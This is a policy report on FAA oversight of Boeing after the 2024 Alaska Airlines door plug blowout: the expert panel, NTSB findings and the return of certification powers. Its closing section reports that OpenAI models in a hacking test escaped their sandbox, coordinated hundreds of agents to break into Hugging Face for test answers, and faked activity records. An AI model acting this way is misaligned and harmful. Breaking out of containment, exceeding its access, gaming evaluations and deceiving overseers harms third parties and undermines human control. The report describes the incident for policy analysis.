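On 5 January 2024, seven weeks before the expert panel reported, a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 about six minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. A door plug fills an opening in the fuselage that some airlines use for an extra emergency exit. The aircraft was climbing through 14,830 feet, and the sudden loss of pressure pulled passengers' belongings out of the hole. Nobody was sitting in the two seats next to the plug. A flight attendant and seven passengers had minor injuries, according to *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), a summary from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents.

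### The missing bolts

Four bolts should have stopped the plug from sliding upward. They were in place when the fuselage reached Boeing's Renton factory from the supplier Spirit AeroSystems, according to a staff memo in the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Implementation of Boeing's Comprehensive Action Plan* (2025), the record of a September 2024 hearing. But the fuselage had damaged rivets, and on 18 September 2023 workers opened the plug to repair them.

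Boeing's procedures required a record of that job, but nobody made one. Workers closed the plug the next day without putting the bolts back, when none of the technicians assigned to such work was on shift. Because there was no record of the opening, no inspector checked the plug afterward. Boeing delivered the aircraft at the end of October, and the plug moved gradually upward over successive flights until it came free.

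The FAA also had a chance to catch the mistake. *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), a DOT Office of Inspector General audit that covered the years before the accident, reports that since November 2019 only FAA employees, not Boeing's unit members, had issued airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX. The FAA had taken that task back from Boeing, but an aircraft with missing bolts still entered service.

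Panel member Javier de Luis told the Senate Commerce Committee that, given the panel's findings, the missing bolts "did not really come as a surprise." He thought extra inspectors would solve only part of the problem, because a mechanic had walked away from an unsecured door without knowing that this was unacceptable. He added that a better design might attach the bolts to the door so that nobody could leave them out.

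### The FAA's immediate measures

The day after the accident, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft with the same kind of plug. On 24 January it approved an inspection procedure that let them return to service. It also barred Boeing from raising 737 MAX production above 38 aircraft a month until quality improved. The FAA sent about 20 more inspectors to Boeing's factories in Washington state and six to Spirit's plant in Wichita, Kansas.

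A six-week audit of Boeing and Spirit began on 17 January. Boeing failed 33 of the 89 parts of its audit, and Spirit failed seven of 13. Auditors saw mechanics fitting a door seal with liquid soap, which was not an approved lubricant.

The production limit was probably the FAA's strongest measure. Boeing receives most of an airliner's price on delivery, so the limit gave the company a financial reason to satisfy the agency. None of the panel's recommendations came with a comparable penalty.

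### Ninety days instead of six months

In recommendations 51 to 53, the panel had tried to ensure follow-up after its own work ended. Boeing was to review all the recommendations within six months and draw up an action plan with milestones for each one. American Machinist's *FAA Report Analyzes Safety at Boeing* (2024) reported that Boeing would then give the FAA the plan and its implementation dates. Panel member Najmedin Meshkati told the Senate Commerce Committee that Boeing and the FAA were also supposed to meet periodically to make sure the work was getting done.

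FAA administrator Michael Whitaker shortened the timetable. On 27 February, the day after the report came out, he met Boeing's chief executive, Dave Calhoun, and gave the company 90 days to produce a plan. The plan had to cover the known production problems, the results of the FAA's audit, the panel's findings and the further development of Boeing's SMS.

The report's own effect is hard to isolate because the FAA combined these demands. The agency would almost certainly have ordered a plan for the factories without the panel, since its audit was already under way. But if the door plug had stayed in place, Boeing would have received a critical report from an agency that, according to RTÉ, Whitaker later said had been "too hands off" before January 2024. Boeing might then have had its full six months, with no limit on production during that time.

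Boeing replaced the head of the 737 program in February 2024 and the head of its commercial airplane business in March, and Kelly Ortberg succeeded Calhoun in August. A retired admiral, Kirkland Donald, led an independent assessment that also shaped Boeing's plan. In April the FAA published its rule requiring aircraft manufacturers to have an SMS, which it had proposed before the panel first met. Boeing had until November 2024 to submit a plan for meeting the rule and until May 2027 to carry it out.

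The panel's influence is easiest to see in areas that had nothing to do with the door plug. Boeing promised to reorganize the engineers in its ODA unit and to give pilots more say in flight deck design, though the accident gave it no particular reason to do either. The missing bolts were reason enough for Boeing to control its factory work better, even without the panel's report.

### Boeing's plan of 30 May

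Boeing presented its plan to the FAA in a three-hour meeting on 30 May 2024. According to the FAA (2024), the agency had given detailed comments while Boeing was writing the plan and held formal reviews after 30 and 60 days. Boeing promised simpler work instructions, closer supervision of suppliers, more internal audits and more training, including two extra weeks of basic training for new factory employees. It also promised to improve its Speak Up reporting system and connect its SMS more closely to its quality system.

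Boeing answered the panel in a separate document. According to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's staff, the document listed a deliverable for each finding and recommendation, in four areas: safety culture and reporting, the SMS, the ODA unit's independence, and human factors and pilots' input. The staff's summary gives a few examples but no completion dates.

The main plan included six measures of the health of Boeing's factories:

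| Measure | What Boeing tracks |
|---|---|
| Employee proficiency | Proficient employees as a share of those needed at a given production rate |
| Escape rework hours | Time spent correcting defects that suppliers or Boeing's own parts plants passed on to final assembly |
| Supplier shortages | Missing parts per manufacturing day |
| Rework hours per airplane | Time spent on repairs in final assembly |
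| Travelers at factory rollout | Unfinished jobs on each airplane when it leaves final assembly |
| Ticketing performance | Defects on each airplane when the FAA certifies it |

Boeing set a limit for each measure and agreed to consult the FAA before changing any of them. For example, if the number of unfinished jobs per airplane rose above its limit, Boeing would have to take corrective action. These measures were an improvement on the course-completion figures Boeing had given the panel.

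Whitaker told the House hearing that the count of unfinished jobs would have revealed a lot of out-of-sequence work before the Alaska Airlines accident. That is plausible, but the count would not have caught the specific mistake with the door plug, because it depends on Boeing's records and the opening of the plug was missing from them.

All six measures also concern production. None tracks whether employees trust Speak Up, whether managers record the concerns they hear, or whether unit members face pressure, so a company could meet every limit while its engineers were still afraid to reject a test report. The FAA said it would also talk to employees to judge whether the changes were working. Those conversations might reveal such a problem, but the FAA did not publish a measure or a target for them.

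FAA experts joined each Boeing team carrying out part of the plan, the agency's senior leaders met the company weekly to review the measures, and Whitaker met the chief executive every quarter. In September, Whitaker told the House subcommittee that Boeing had made progress on unfinished work, partly by sending about 100 inspectors to Spirit's plant, but that he expected changing the culture to take three to five years. Boeing had prepared a safety training program but put it on hold during contract negotiations with its union.

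### What panel members told the Senate

De Luis, Meshkati and Tracy Dillinger testified on 17 April 2024, midway through Boeing's 90 days. Senator Eric Schmitt asked what the company had changed since the report. Dillinger replied that the panel had "in effect, disbanded" and that following up was now the FAA's responsibility. De Luis said he did not believe Boeing had carried out any of the recommendations yet, but noted that only a few weeks had passed. He called the recommendations "a really good set of first steps" but not a complete remedy.

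Schmitt complained, fairly, that nobody from Boeing was at the hearing to answer questions. The committee's chair, Maria Cantwell, said she planned to hear from the FAA first and then the company, because the committee's job was to oversee the agency. Senators therefore questioned three people who no longer had access to Boeing about what Boeing was doing.

At the hearing, Senator Marsha Blackburn asked whether the panel had interviewed any whistleblowers. Dillinger did not recall that it had. She said this was outside the panel's task and that she did not think members had known of the whistleblowers at the time. The panel's findings on retaliation therefore came mostly from employees who had not taken their complaints outside the company. This makes the findings somewhat more persuasive, because they don't depend on people already in a public dispute with Boeing. However, the panel also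 missed some of the people who could have described retaliation in the most detail.

De Luis argued that Boeing was changing too slowly, given the seriousness of two fatal crashes. He asked Congress to keep up the pressure and to refuse Boeing exemptions from safety rules. Senator Tammy Duckworth said that Boeing was still seeking an exemption for its next version of the MAX after the door plug accident, and that it withdrew the request only under pressure. Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, was more cautious about passing new laws. He pointed out that the FAA had not finished carrying out the 2020 Act, or even the aviation law of 2018.

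House members raised the same concern in September. Garret Graves, who chaired the aviation subcommittee, told Whitaker that the FAA's response to the earlier MAX crisis had partly derailed its work on the 2018 law, and that this must not happen again. By then the FAA also had to implement a new aviation law of about 1,000 pages. FAA staff had to divide their time between the panel's recommendations and hundreds of other tasks, most of which Congress had made mandatory.

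### The inspector general's audit of the FAA

On 9 October 2024, the Transportation Department's inspector general published an audit of the FAA's oversight of Boeing's factories. Members of Congress had requested it in 2021 and 2022, so it was not a response to the panel or the accident. But it did test whether the FAA could supervise Boeing's safety management, which the panel had doubted.

The DOT Office of Inspector General found that the FAA had audited Boeing's SMS only once, in June 2021, six months after Boeing put it in place. The FAA found no violations and did not formally review the system again, so it missed a basic gap. Boeing handled manufacturing defects in its quality system and did not pass them to the SMS. The Inspector General's auditors learned this by asking Boeing how its data moved. Employees had told the panel of a similar separation, so this is one of the panel's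 best-supported criticisms.

The FAA carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing's factories between 2021 and 2023, when its policy required only 54. But inspectors largely chose what to examine, often in areas they already knew, and they seldom worked outside the first shift from Monday to Friday. Final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes, and the FAA had no complete list of those it had checked. Inspectors could therefore check some tasks several times and miss others entirely, such as those Boeing performed only at night.

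FAA inspectors also accepted weak explanations from Boeing. The company attributed repeated violations at one supplier to "[p]rogram mindset institutionalized inertia in the inherited legacy build process mindset," and the FAA accepted this wording at least three times. The explanation is vague, but it seems to describe a problem with the supplier's culture, yet the agency approved corrections to the inspection process instead.

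The findings on undue pressure are most directly relevant to delegation. Boeing had reported 34 allegations to the FAA, which had closed 14 of them after an average of 335 days. The other 20 had been under review for an average of more than 454 days. An engineer could therefore still be waiting for the FAA to resolve her complaint when Boeing managers made that year's decisions about her pay.

Boeing and the FAA both caused delays. Boeing took almost six months on average to tell the FAA about an allegation until it revised its procedures in June 2023. It then reported allegations within seven days, but still left out details the agency needed to judge Boeing's investigations. The FAA then added a second layer of internal review, which lengthened its timetable from 30 days to 75.

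In August 2023, while the panel was working, FAA officials began a request to let Boeing's unit issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 and 787 again. The official who drafted it said the quality of Boeing's aircraft was steadily improving. The auditors analyzed that official's own data on the 737 and found that the average number of problems per final inspection had instead risen by 0.091 a month, or almost three per aircraft between December 2020 and July 2023.

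The managers behind the request did not know that colleagues were still investigating allegations of pressure in the unit, although they thought such pressure was most likely in final inspection. When auditors asked for the criteria for returning the authority, the FAA said it had some but could not produce them. Senior officials had not approved the request when the door plug blew out.

This is a more serious problem for the FAA than anything in the panel's seven recommendations to it. The panel had set no test of Boeing's fitness, and the FAA, which was supposed to decide whether Boeing was fit, could not produce one either. The inspector general recommended specific, measurable criteria and regular evaluations of Boeing's SMS. The FAA agreed to all 16 of the audit's recommendations and set target dates for them ranging from March 2025 to March 2028.

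### Checking the FAA's duties under section 103

The FAA announced on 5 September 2024 that it agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations. Of these, 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). The agency added that it was "tracking the completion of each one." Measured against section 103, its record was as follows:

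| Provision | What happened |
|---|---|
| Publish the panel's report within five days | The FAA published it on 26 February 2024, the date of the report |
| Explain any rejected recommendation within six months | The FAA rejected none, so it owed no explanation. It announced its position ten days after the six months had passed |
| Report to Congress within a year on Boeing's fitness, the recommendations, focused oversight and staffing | No copy appears to be public, and it is unclear whether the committees received one |
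| Limit, suspend or end Boeing's ODA (optional) | The FAA announced no restriction based on the panel's findings in 2024, but kept the certificates it had taken back in 2019 and 2022 |

The one-year report, due in February 2025, matters most because it was to contain the FAA's formal conclusion on Boeing's fitness. The agency may have sent it privately, as the law allowed. Whitaker had commented informally on some of the same issues in September 2024, when he answered questions at a public hearing. He said the FAA was not ready to return the certificates and that Boeing was "not where they need to be yet."

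No count of completed recommendations seems to be public either. In December 2025 the FAA still said on its certification reform page that it was tracking them, but gave no number. It also dated the panel's recommendations to September 2024, though that is when the FAA accepted them. That month the agency's committee database listed the ODA Expert Panel's report as "Open", which could mean that some of the work was unfinished or only that nobody had updated the entry.

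Because there was no count, only the FAA and Boeing could know how much they had done once the panel dissolved. The FAA was also judging its own progress on the seven recommendations addressed to it. The panel's former members had read Boeing's procedures and could have recognized a superficial change, but they no longer had access to new documents, and their confidentiality agreements restricted what they could say about the old ones. The inspector general's 16 recommendations, by contrast, had public deadlines, and the office that wrote them still existed and was keeping each one open until the FAA finished the work.

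Even a published count would depend on what the FAA accepts as completing a recommendation. The panel recommended that every Boeing site have an Aviation Safety Action Program, which takes confidential reports. In its plan, Boeing promised one with the machinists' union. That program would not by itself cover engineers, whom another union represents, or employees with no union. The FAA could record the recommendation as complete when the machinists' program starts or wait until every site has one, and it has not published the standard it uses.

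## New investigations and the return of Boeing's powers, 2025 to 2026

In June 2025 the NTSB finished investigating the door plug accident and asked the FAA to convene another independent panel on Boeing's safety culture. Thirteen months later, the FAA let Boeing resume certifying all its new 737 MAX and 787 airliners as safe to fly. The agency does not appear to have convened a second panel in the meantime.

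### A warning system that worked too slowly

The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) found that the accident happened because Boeing had not given factory workers the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow its procedure for removing parts, and that the FAA's ineffective surveillance contributed. The NTSB also concluded that in the two years before the aircraft was built, Boeing's voluntary SMS was "immature", lacked formal FAA oversight and did not identify the risk in advance. In its press release, the NTSB called the system "inadequate" instead.

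Boeing had plenty of warning about its instruction for removing parts. The instruction was more than 50 pages long and gave more exceptions to the process than guidance on when to use it. Boeing revised it 11 times between 2013 and 2023. From 2018 to 2023 it came up in 16 compliance cases, nine of which Boeing itself reported to the FAA. Employees also sent 35 reports about it through Speak Up between January 2019 and April 2024.

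In June 2023 Boeing began a formal risk assessment of part removals, the kind of work an SMS is meant to do. Three months later, workers opened the door plug without recording it, and the assessment was still unfinished when the plug blew out in January 2024. The NTSB faulted Boeing for reacting to events instead of anticipating them. That is fair, but slowness seems to have been at least as serious a fault. Employees had reported the hazard and the company had recognized it, but no effective correction reached the factory in time. In James Reason's terms, Boeing's learning culture was weaker than its reporting culture.

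Boeing also never assessed the risks of relying on a less experienced workforce after the pandemic. The head of the 737 program estimated that the share of its employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen over a decade from about half to 25 or 30 percent. Before raising production, Boeing reviewed whether the factory could build more aircraft, checking things such as the supply of parts and workers, but it didn't consider whether new employees might make dangerous mistakes. The expert panel had already criticized Boeing for failing to assess safety risks in this way when it made business decisions.

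The FAA had accepted the SMS in 2020 largely because of its design. An FAA adviser who had helped Boeing develop the system told the NTSB that the agency accepted it because it established the necessary processes and procedures. Boeing did not expect to fully integrate it into the production line until 2025. None of the FAA inspectors the NTSB interviewed had been trained to oversee an SMS, and none had audited Boeing's. Other staff presumably conducted the only audit the inspector general found, from June 2021.

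FAA inspectors recorded 68 alleged violations at the Renton factory in the year to September 2023, but none of the records mentioned the part-removal instruction. The agency also usually destroyed its compliance records five years after closing a case, which made it harder to recognize a problem that had lasted ten years.

### What factory workers said about safety culture

After the accident, the NTSB interviewed people who worked on the 737 production line, including mechanics, quality staff and front-line managers. None of a group of 15 could explain what an SMS was or what Boeing's safety policy required. Most thought "safety culture" meant avoiding injuries at work. The expert panel had found similar confusion in 2023, and the NTSB interviews support that finding because different people conducted them for a different purpose.

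The workers' answers about speaking up were more mixed. Most felt comfortable taking concerns to their managers, and few had ever used Boeing's formal reporting programs. Several mentioned pressure, but most of them saw deadlines as a normal part of the job, and none said the company had pushed them to do work beyond their abilities. But one manager somewhat feared reprisal for reporting problems, and a quality technician felt that others disregarded her. A leader on the door team did not trust the reporting systems to keep him anonymous, and felt he had faced reprisals while Boeing was trying to find out who had opened the plug.

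No one on the door team told investigators that they knew who had opened the door. The NTSB said that fear of punishment would discourage anyone who did know from saying so, but it had no evidence that anyone was hiding the answer.

Fifteen people could not represent the whole workforce, so the NTSB developed a safety culture survey for Boeing employees and planned to launch it on 1 October 2024. The machinists went on strike about two weeks before that date, and the NTSB postponed the survey until at least mid-January because the dispute might bias the answers. The strike lasted seven weeks. In December the investigators dropped the survey because they thought the results would no longer reflect the culture of September 2023, when the factory was building the Alaska Airlines aircraft.

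The NTSB therefore concluded that it could not assess Boeing's safety culture or say whether harmful pressure existed on the production line. Dropping the survey made sense for an accident investigation, which has to explain a past event. But a survey in 2025 would have given the FAA a baseline from a body that neither built nor certified aircraft, and a later survey could have shown whether employees' trust was growing.

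### The recommendation for a second panel

The NTSB instead recommended that the FAA "[c]onvene an independent panel to conduct a comprehensive review" of safety culture at Boeing Commercial Airplanes. It based this on its conclusion that Boeing's SMS could succeed only with "accurate and ongoing data about its safety culture". Boeing was to use the panel's findings to develop the SMS and connect the SMS to its quality system. The NTSB made 11 new recommendations to the FAA, including this one (A-25-22), and eight to Boeing.

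The NTSB suggested that the expert panel's methods could be applied to the production lines, and said the panel had concentrated on Boeing's ODA unit. That description understates the panel's work, because the panel also interviewed line workers. A second panel would still be useful, because it could publish the response rates and counts that the first one left out and check whether employees understood more in 2025 or 2026 than they had in 2023.

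The recommendation does not specify who should sit on the panel, what records it could read or whether the FAA should publish its report. The first panel's power to read Boeing's unredacted files came from section 103, so a new panel would need Boeing's consent, the FAA's help or another law to read them. A single review would produce "ongoing" data only if the panel set up a survey that somebody else continued.

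Federal law requires the secretary of transportation to answer an NTSB recommendation in writing within 90 days, but the FAA can refuse it. As of early December 2026, the FAA does not appear to have announced a panel or published a response to A-25-22, and it is unclear whether it has accepted the recommendation.

The same accident shows that the FAA can decline to follow an NTSB recommendation. In 2011 the NTSB asked the FAA to require airlines to train pilots better in using oxygen masks, including how to keep communicating while wearing them. The FAA planned a notice to its inspectors, dropped it in 2013 and issued advice instead. The NTSB closed the recommendation as "Unacceptable Action". When the Alaska Airlines pilots took off their masks after the plug blew out in 2024, they could no longer hear each other because they had not completed the steps that switch the sound back to their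 headsets. They put the masks on again and landed safely.

### The rule requiring manufacturers to have an SMS

Boeing's SMS was voluntary when the door plug came off, but an FAA rule will require the company to have one by late May 2027. The rule took effect on 28 May 2024 and gave Boeing 36 months to comply. It covers companies that hold both the design and production approvals for a product, and designers that license others to build their products. It also covers commuter airlines, charter operators and air tour companies. The NTSB and two advisory committees had recommended such a rule, and Congress had ordered it in the 2020 Act.

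In practice, the rule mainly changes enforcement. An FAA manager told the NTSB that before the rule, the agency had no guidance for overseeing a voluntary program. An inspector who thought Boeing was using its SMS badly had no regulation to cite. From 2027, a serious weakness in the SMS can be a violation. The FAA also expects problems in a company's quality system to trigger risk assessments in its SMS, which would close the gap the inspector general found between the two systems at Boeing.

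FAA staff assigned to Boeing told the NTSB they had no concerns about the company's ability to meet the deadline. But compliance will not answer the questions about its culture, because Boeing had already satisfied the FAA once with a system that many of its employees did not understand.

### How the FAA returned the certificates

In May 2025, the FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years, beginning on 1 June. This was the closest thing to a public decision on Boeing's fitness since the expert panel reported. By renewing the authorization, the agency implied that Boeing was fit to keep at least the tasks it already had. In later announcements, the FAA mentioned the renewal but gave no reasons for it.

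The FAA had issued every airworthiness certificate for the 737 MAX since 2019 and for the 787 since 2022. On 26 September 2025, the FAA (2025) announced that Boeing's unit would again issue some of them, starting on 29 September. Boeing and the FAA would issue the certificates in alternate weeks. The agency cited a review of production quality and said the change would free inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly.

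A good argument for moving the inspectors is that the FAA itself had certified the Alaska Airlines aircraft without noticing the missing bolts. Inspectors who watch mechanics at work may notice them opening a door plug without recording it, which they would probably miss if they first saw the aircraft when it was finished.

On 17 July 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that Boeing could issue all the certificates for both models from 20 July. Its main evidence was that, over eight months of alternating weeks, it had seen "comparable production quality findings" whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates. Administrator Bryan Bedford said the agency was "confident it can be done safely".

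This was a better test than any the FAA had when its officials first considered returning the certificates in 2023. Suppose FAA inspectors found an average of five problems per aircraft in their weeks, and unit members found two in theirs. Because the aircraft came from the same factory, the most likely explanation would be that unit members were missing problems or ignoring them to protect the delivery schedule. Similar numbers suggest that neither was happening on a large scale, so the comparison is indirect evidence about pressure on unit members as well as about quality.

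The test has three weaknesses. Boeing's managers and unit members knew that the FAA was comparing their work with its own, so they had a reason to be especially careful during those months. The test also can't reveal a defect that both groups overlook, like the missing bolts. Finally, the FAA's announcement doesn't give the number of findings or the range the agency would have accepted as comparable, and it doesn't mention the measurable criteria that the inspector general had asked for in 2024.

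The FAA cited no evidence about Boeing's safety culture. In September 2025 it said inspectors would observe that culture and make sure employees could report problems "without fear of retribution." In its July 2026 announcement, the FAA gave no results from those observations and said only that its future oversight would include "closely observing and assessing" Boeing's SMS and safety culture. The agency may have looked at culture privately, but it did not publicly make the return of the certificates depend on it. It also returned them ten months before Boeing had to comply with the SMS rule.

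During the same period, the FAA raised its limit on 737 MAX production in steps, from 38 aircraft a month to 47 by the summer of 2026, according to the Associated Press article *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026). The FAA can still take back the certificates or lower the limit, but either step would now disrupt deliveries that Boeing and its airline customers are counting on.

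### The fine for pressuring a unit member

Two weeks before returning the first certificates, the FAA (2025) proposed fining Boeing $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Most were among the hundreds of quality violations the FAA had found at Boeing's factory in Renton and Spirit's in Wichita. Boeing had also presented two unairworthy aircraft for certification.

One violation was directly relevant to the expert panel's concerns. A unit member had decided that a 737 MAX did not comply with the applicable standards, and a Boeing employee from outside the unit pressed the member to approve it anyway so the company could meet its delivery schedule. The FAA did not say whether the member gave in.

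This is stronger evidence of interference than a survey answer, because the regulator investigated the case and found a violation. It happened after Boeing had reorganized the unit's reporting lines and appointed an ombudsperson, while the panel was finishing its work or shortly before. One case can't show how common such pressure was, but it does show that a unit member with an independent supervisor could face pressure from someone else at Boeing.

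Boeing paid the full amount in January 2026. According to *Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* (Ryan, 2026), the payment became public only in September, when Reuters reported it. So the public did not know how the case had ended when the FAA returned the remaining certificates in July.

The FAA said it had used its maximum legal authority, but the fine was small for a company of Boeing's size, at less than twice the 2022 annual bonus of the head of its commercial airplane business. In 2021 Boeing had agreed to pay $6.6 million in penalties, partly over two earlier cases of alleged pressure on unit members. The FAA said then that the 2020 Act would let it impose "even greater civil penalties" for such conduct. The 2025 fine was less than half the 2021 amount, and the FAA's announcement does not show how much of it was for pressuring the unit member. The threat of again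 losing the power to issue certificates is probably a better deterrent, because that would cost Boeing far more than the fine.

### Boeing's claims of improvement

When the FAA proposed the fine, Boeing said it was still working to strengthen its safety culture, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes to Fine Boeing $3.1M Over Widespread Safety Violations* (2025). The company also pointed to the safety and quality plan it had adopted in 2024 under FAA oversight, Michigan Public (2025) reported. Its best evidence on culture is still its 2025 survey, in which perceptions of interference improved. Boeing paid for the survey and reported the results itself.

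Some outside observers agree that the company has changed. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy thought safety standards had improved since Kelly Ortberg became chief executive in 2024, but that Boeing had more to show, according to American Machinist's *NTSB Documents Boeing, FAA Failures*. Michael Graham, another member of the NTSB's board, listed some of the changes in a statement attached to the accident report. He counted at least 20, including these:

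- Boeing revised the part-removal instruction, and only employees with extra training may start a removal.
- It assesses safety risks before an aircraft moves to the next stage of assembly.
- It added inspections at nine critical points on the 737 production line.

An inspector can check these changes by visiting the factory, and the changes directly address the causes of the accident. Graham went further and wrote that Boeing was clearly focused on improving safety culture across its whole airliner business. But the NTSB had just concluded that it could not assess that culture, so he was judging Boeing's intentions from what it had done.

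There is now some independent evidence that Boeing's final inspections are sound, but nothing comparable on whether its employees feel safe reporting problems. Since the NTSB's interviews, no outside body appears to have published a measure of trust or fear of retaliation at Boeing. The FAA's inspectors may have formed a view from their conversations in the factories, but the agency has not published one.

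It may also be too early to measure lasting change. Michael Whitaker's September 2024 estimate to the House implies that the work will finish between 2027 and 2029, but the FAA let Boeing issue certificates again after less than two years.

Two events in November 2026 could offer further evidence. The FAA ordered inspections of 787s because records of some production checks were missing (Ryan, *FAA Orders 787 Inspections Over Missing Boeing Records*, 2026). The missed checks raised concerns that lightning could ignite a fuel tank. Missing paperwork also contributed to the door plug accident, but the order provides little evidence about Boeing's recent progress unless the affected aircraft were built after the company's reforms.

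Boeing was also planning layoffs. Australian Aviation's *Boeing silent on additional layoffs as watchdog launches new probe* (2026) reports that representatives of the engineers' union said the company would not rule out exceeding its 5 percent target. The NTSB had criticized Boeing for not assessing the risks of its last big workforce change. If Boeing uses its SMS to decide which jobs it can safely cut, and shows the FAA the result, that would be better evidence of a changed culture than another policy statement.

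### The inspector general's new audit

The Transportation Department's inspector general opened another audit of the FAA's oversight of manufacturers in November 2026. The audit covers Boeing, other aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers, according to *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen* on the German news site airliners.de. The auditors will examine the FAA's recently revised method of judging risk at manufacturers and how the agency checks the quality systems that manufacturers use to supervise suppliers in the United States and abroad.

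The FAA uses the risk method to decide what to inspect. The NTSB could not tell whether or how the old method accounted for violations from earlier years, which helps explain why inspectors had not concentrated on part removals. The audit could show whether the revised method would direct inspectors to a recurring problem.

Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026) noted that the audit came as the FAA was returning more authority to Boeing. The inspector general will therefore study a system in which the FAA has already given up its final check on each aircraft. The previous audit ran from July 2022 to October 2024. If the new one takes as long, the inspector general will publish the report in early 2029, several months after the FAA has to decide whether to renew Boeing's ODA again.

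The announced topics do not include safety culture at Boeing, so the audit is not a substitute for the panel the NTSB recommended.

### A similar panel for the FAA

The Senate Commerce Committee published Senator Maria Cantwell's substitute text for S. 3700, the FAA SMS Compliance Review Act of 2026. The substitute would create a panel much like the one Najmedin Meshkati had suggested for the government's own safety program. It is unclear how far the bill has advanced since.

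The proposed panel would examine how well the FAA's SMS works, whether FAA staff understand it, and what the agency does with reports from its voluntary safety reporting programs. It would also judge whether the FAA's safety culture promotes its SMS, the reverse of Congress's question about whether Boeing's safety management processes promoted a safety culture. To answer that, the panel would have to study how FAA employees behave.

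Cantwell's text changes several of the rules in section 103:

| | Panel on Boeing | Proposed panel on the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Voting members | 24 | At least 18 |
| FAA employees | Five voting members | Up to five advisers without a vote |
| Support needed for a finding | 10 members | Two thirds of appointed members |
| Support needed for a recommendation | 18 members | Two thirds of appointed members |
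| Time to report after the first meeting | 270 days | 180 days |
| Reports to Congress on progress | One, within a year | The first within 180 days, then every 90 days until two years after the panel's report |

The progress reports would fix one of the main weaknesses of the Boeing review. The FAA would report to Congress up to seven times on each recommendation it had accepted, although the text does not require the agency to publish those reports. The new panel would disband as soon as it submitted its report, as the first one did, so the FAA would again judge its own progress.

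The higher threshold for findings is a step backward, because it would make criticism of the FAA harder to publish than criticism of Boeing was. The threshold is also ambiguous, because the text lists two non-voting members among the appointed ones. With the minimum membership, a finding would need 12 votes if only voting members count and 14 if all appointed members do. Members without enough votes for a finding could still attach a dissent.

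The FAA would also have more control over this panel than Boeing had over the first. Its administrator would appoint the members, although the unions would choose their own representatives. Interviews with FAA employees would need both a majority vote of the panel and the administrator's approval, whereas Section 103 did not let Boeing's chief executive veto interviews.

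## What current law allows governments to order at AI developers

No American or EU law in force in December 2026 expressly lets an authority order an outside review of a frontier developer's safety culture. Several authorities can demand documents, and the European Commission can have independent experts test a model. Illinois will require annual outside audits from 2028, but the auditors will mainly check whether a company follows its published safety plan. A bill pending in Congress would give outside reviewers access to a developer's internal records and staff.

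### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, broke out of a test and attacked another company. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computer systems, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in an internal service to reach the open internet, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI said the models had reasoned that the test answers might be there.

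About 1,200 AI agents had coordinated through an improvised message board, and some 700 of them joined the attack, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. The agents had first crossed the boundary to the internet on 26 May. OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, and both times the company let the evaluations continue.

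A government could learn from testing these models whether they can still break out, but not why the evaluations continued after two warnings. To find that out, someone would have to read the internal messages about the warnings and interview the people who received them, which is closer to what the expert panel did at Boeing.

OpenAI did let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, but it set the terms. Mission Local reports that the investigation covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July. The researchers agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company had investigated and fixed the failure. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode AI, praised their report but said it "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures."

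### California's duty to report

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of their models, according to the California Legislature's text of the bill. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or sooner if someone is in imminent danger, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

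Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Most of the law's categories require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, and only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Investigators later found that agents had faked records of their activity. Since OpenAI was testing for hacking, not deception, one could argue that this category applied. No court appears to have considered the question.

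Even if the incident had been reportable, the state would have learned little from the report. Under the section of SB 53 reproduced by Counsel Stack, a report is to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. SB 53 does not authorize the Office of Emergency Services to demand the underlying logs, enter the company's premises or interview its staff. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law.

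California's attorney general has more power. Under SB 53, the office can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own framework, makes prohibited deceptive statements or fails to publish or report what the law requires, according to Wilson Sonsini (2025). The attorney general can also subpoena documents and witnesses in an investigation under California's Government Code. But a poor safety culture is not itself a violation, so the attorney general would have to connect it to a broken promise or another violation.

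California Attorney General Rob Bonta is investigating the OpenAI attack. He may have a better basis for asking about internal decisions at OpenAI than at other developers, because OpenAI signed a binding agreement with him when it restructured in 2025. The agreement requires an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico. A settlement could in principle require OpenAI to accept an outside review of its culture, but nobody has announced a settlement.

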